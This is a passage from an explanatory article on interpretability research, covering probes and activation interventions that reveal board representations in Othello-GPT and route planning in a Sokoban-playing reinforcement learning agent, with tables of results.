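| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99% |

A little algebra explains why the linear probe for colors failed. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when the product m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe that reads m and t can only compute

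$$w_1 m + w_2 t + b.$$

To identify black, this sum must be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the first two sums add up to 2b, and so do the last two, so the first two can't both be positive while the last two are both negative. A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

The 75% accuracy fits this explanation. Averaged over a full game, about 46% of the squares are empty. A probe that recognized every empty square but guessed the color of every disc would be right about 73% of the time (46% plus half of the remaining 54%). The linear probe seems to have learned little beyond which squares were occupied.

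Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "mine" and "yours" and black and white, and a separate linear probe for each player's turns would have read the colors easily. "Mine" and "yours" suit the task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players, while with black and white the network would need two versions of it. Othello-GPT learned this frame of reference in training, whereas AlphaZero's designers built it into the input, which labels pieces as the player's own or the opponent's and turns the board around when Black is to move. The Atari agents that received positions relative to the player benefited from a similar change, which people also made by hand.

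Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used the board. In 1,000 unfinished games, they changed one square in the network's activations and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The table shows the average number of wrong predictions, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed.

| Change | No intervention | Nonlinear method | Adding a linear vector |
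|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a single vector at each layer removed 96% of the errors for flipped discs and 99% for removed ones. In the original study, interventions had worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't merely have memorized sequences of moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses probes that represent the square and its color separately instead of learning an unrelated direction for every combination. Interventions with these probes also left almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several squares at once. The network's representation therefore resembles a predicate such as mine(square), which means the same thing for every square.

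Legal moves in Othello depend only on which squares are mine, yours or empty. A perfect predictor would therefore make the same predictions for two boards with the same labels, whatever it computed inside, so the vocabulary would pass the equal-values test if the network predicted moves well. The interventions were needed to show that this network uses the labels.

The Othello network doesn't seem to use its representation of the board for everything. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first contained the whole board and which first contained the right moves. If the network always worked out the board first, the moves should appear in a later layer. From about the thirtieth of the game's 60 moves, they sometimes appeared in an earlier one, and this became more common toward the end. The network may use a shortcut when few squares are left, such as checking whether an empty square is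 surrounded by discs of one kind. Interventions on the board representation still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably combines several methods. The probes also found that the network represents whether a disc was flipped on the current move, a concept people hadn't needed to describe the board. Removing this concept from the activations for one disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

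### Sokoban: reading a plan before the agent carries it out

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which learned to solve these puzzles by trial and error. The agent has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and it updates this memory three times before every move.

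Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan in terms of two concepts:

- from which direction the player will next step onto a square, if at all
- in which direction the player will next push a box off a square, if at all

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The value depends on what this particular agent does later, so the researchers could label each board only after the agent had finished the puzzle. By contrast, a program can compute "left of" from the current board alone, using a fixed formula.

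A linear probe for one square has just 160 weights (32 numbers times five values). Probes that read the agent's memory predicted both concepts far better than probes that read the board. The board probes were a somewhat weak baseline, because they covered only one square or a three-by-three patch, while the right push may depend on a wall at the other end of the grid. The comparison still shows that the memory for each square contains information from elsewhere on the board.

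When drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the agent sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps at the start, which gave it 15 extra updates, the predictions became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about when the two concepts became readable. Repeating the same update to extend a route resembles repeatedly applying the rule for "path" in the planning languages.

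For the interventions, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

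| Layer | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often for the player's route, and their results varied widely. In layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than 40% of the levels. Almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes be enough to send the player the other way. The layer 3 results for boxes are better evidence that the agent uses the concept, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

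Even in that layer, about one box intervention in five failed. The special levels also offered a choice between two known routes, so the success rates don't measure what share of the agent's ordinary moves follows from the plan the probes read. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from individual examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but left open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

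The probes also don't explain how the agent produces its plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies this in the same type of agent, and describes the earlier argument that the agent searches from both ends as qualitative. It examines the network's kernels, the small grids of weights that combine each square's numbers with those of its neighbors, and follows the activations over time. Its explanation refers to channels that hold paths and kernels that extend them. Those kernels are parts of a procedure, so a list of facts about the board, or even about the agent's future moves, would leave them out.
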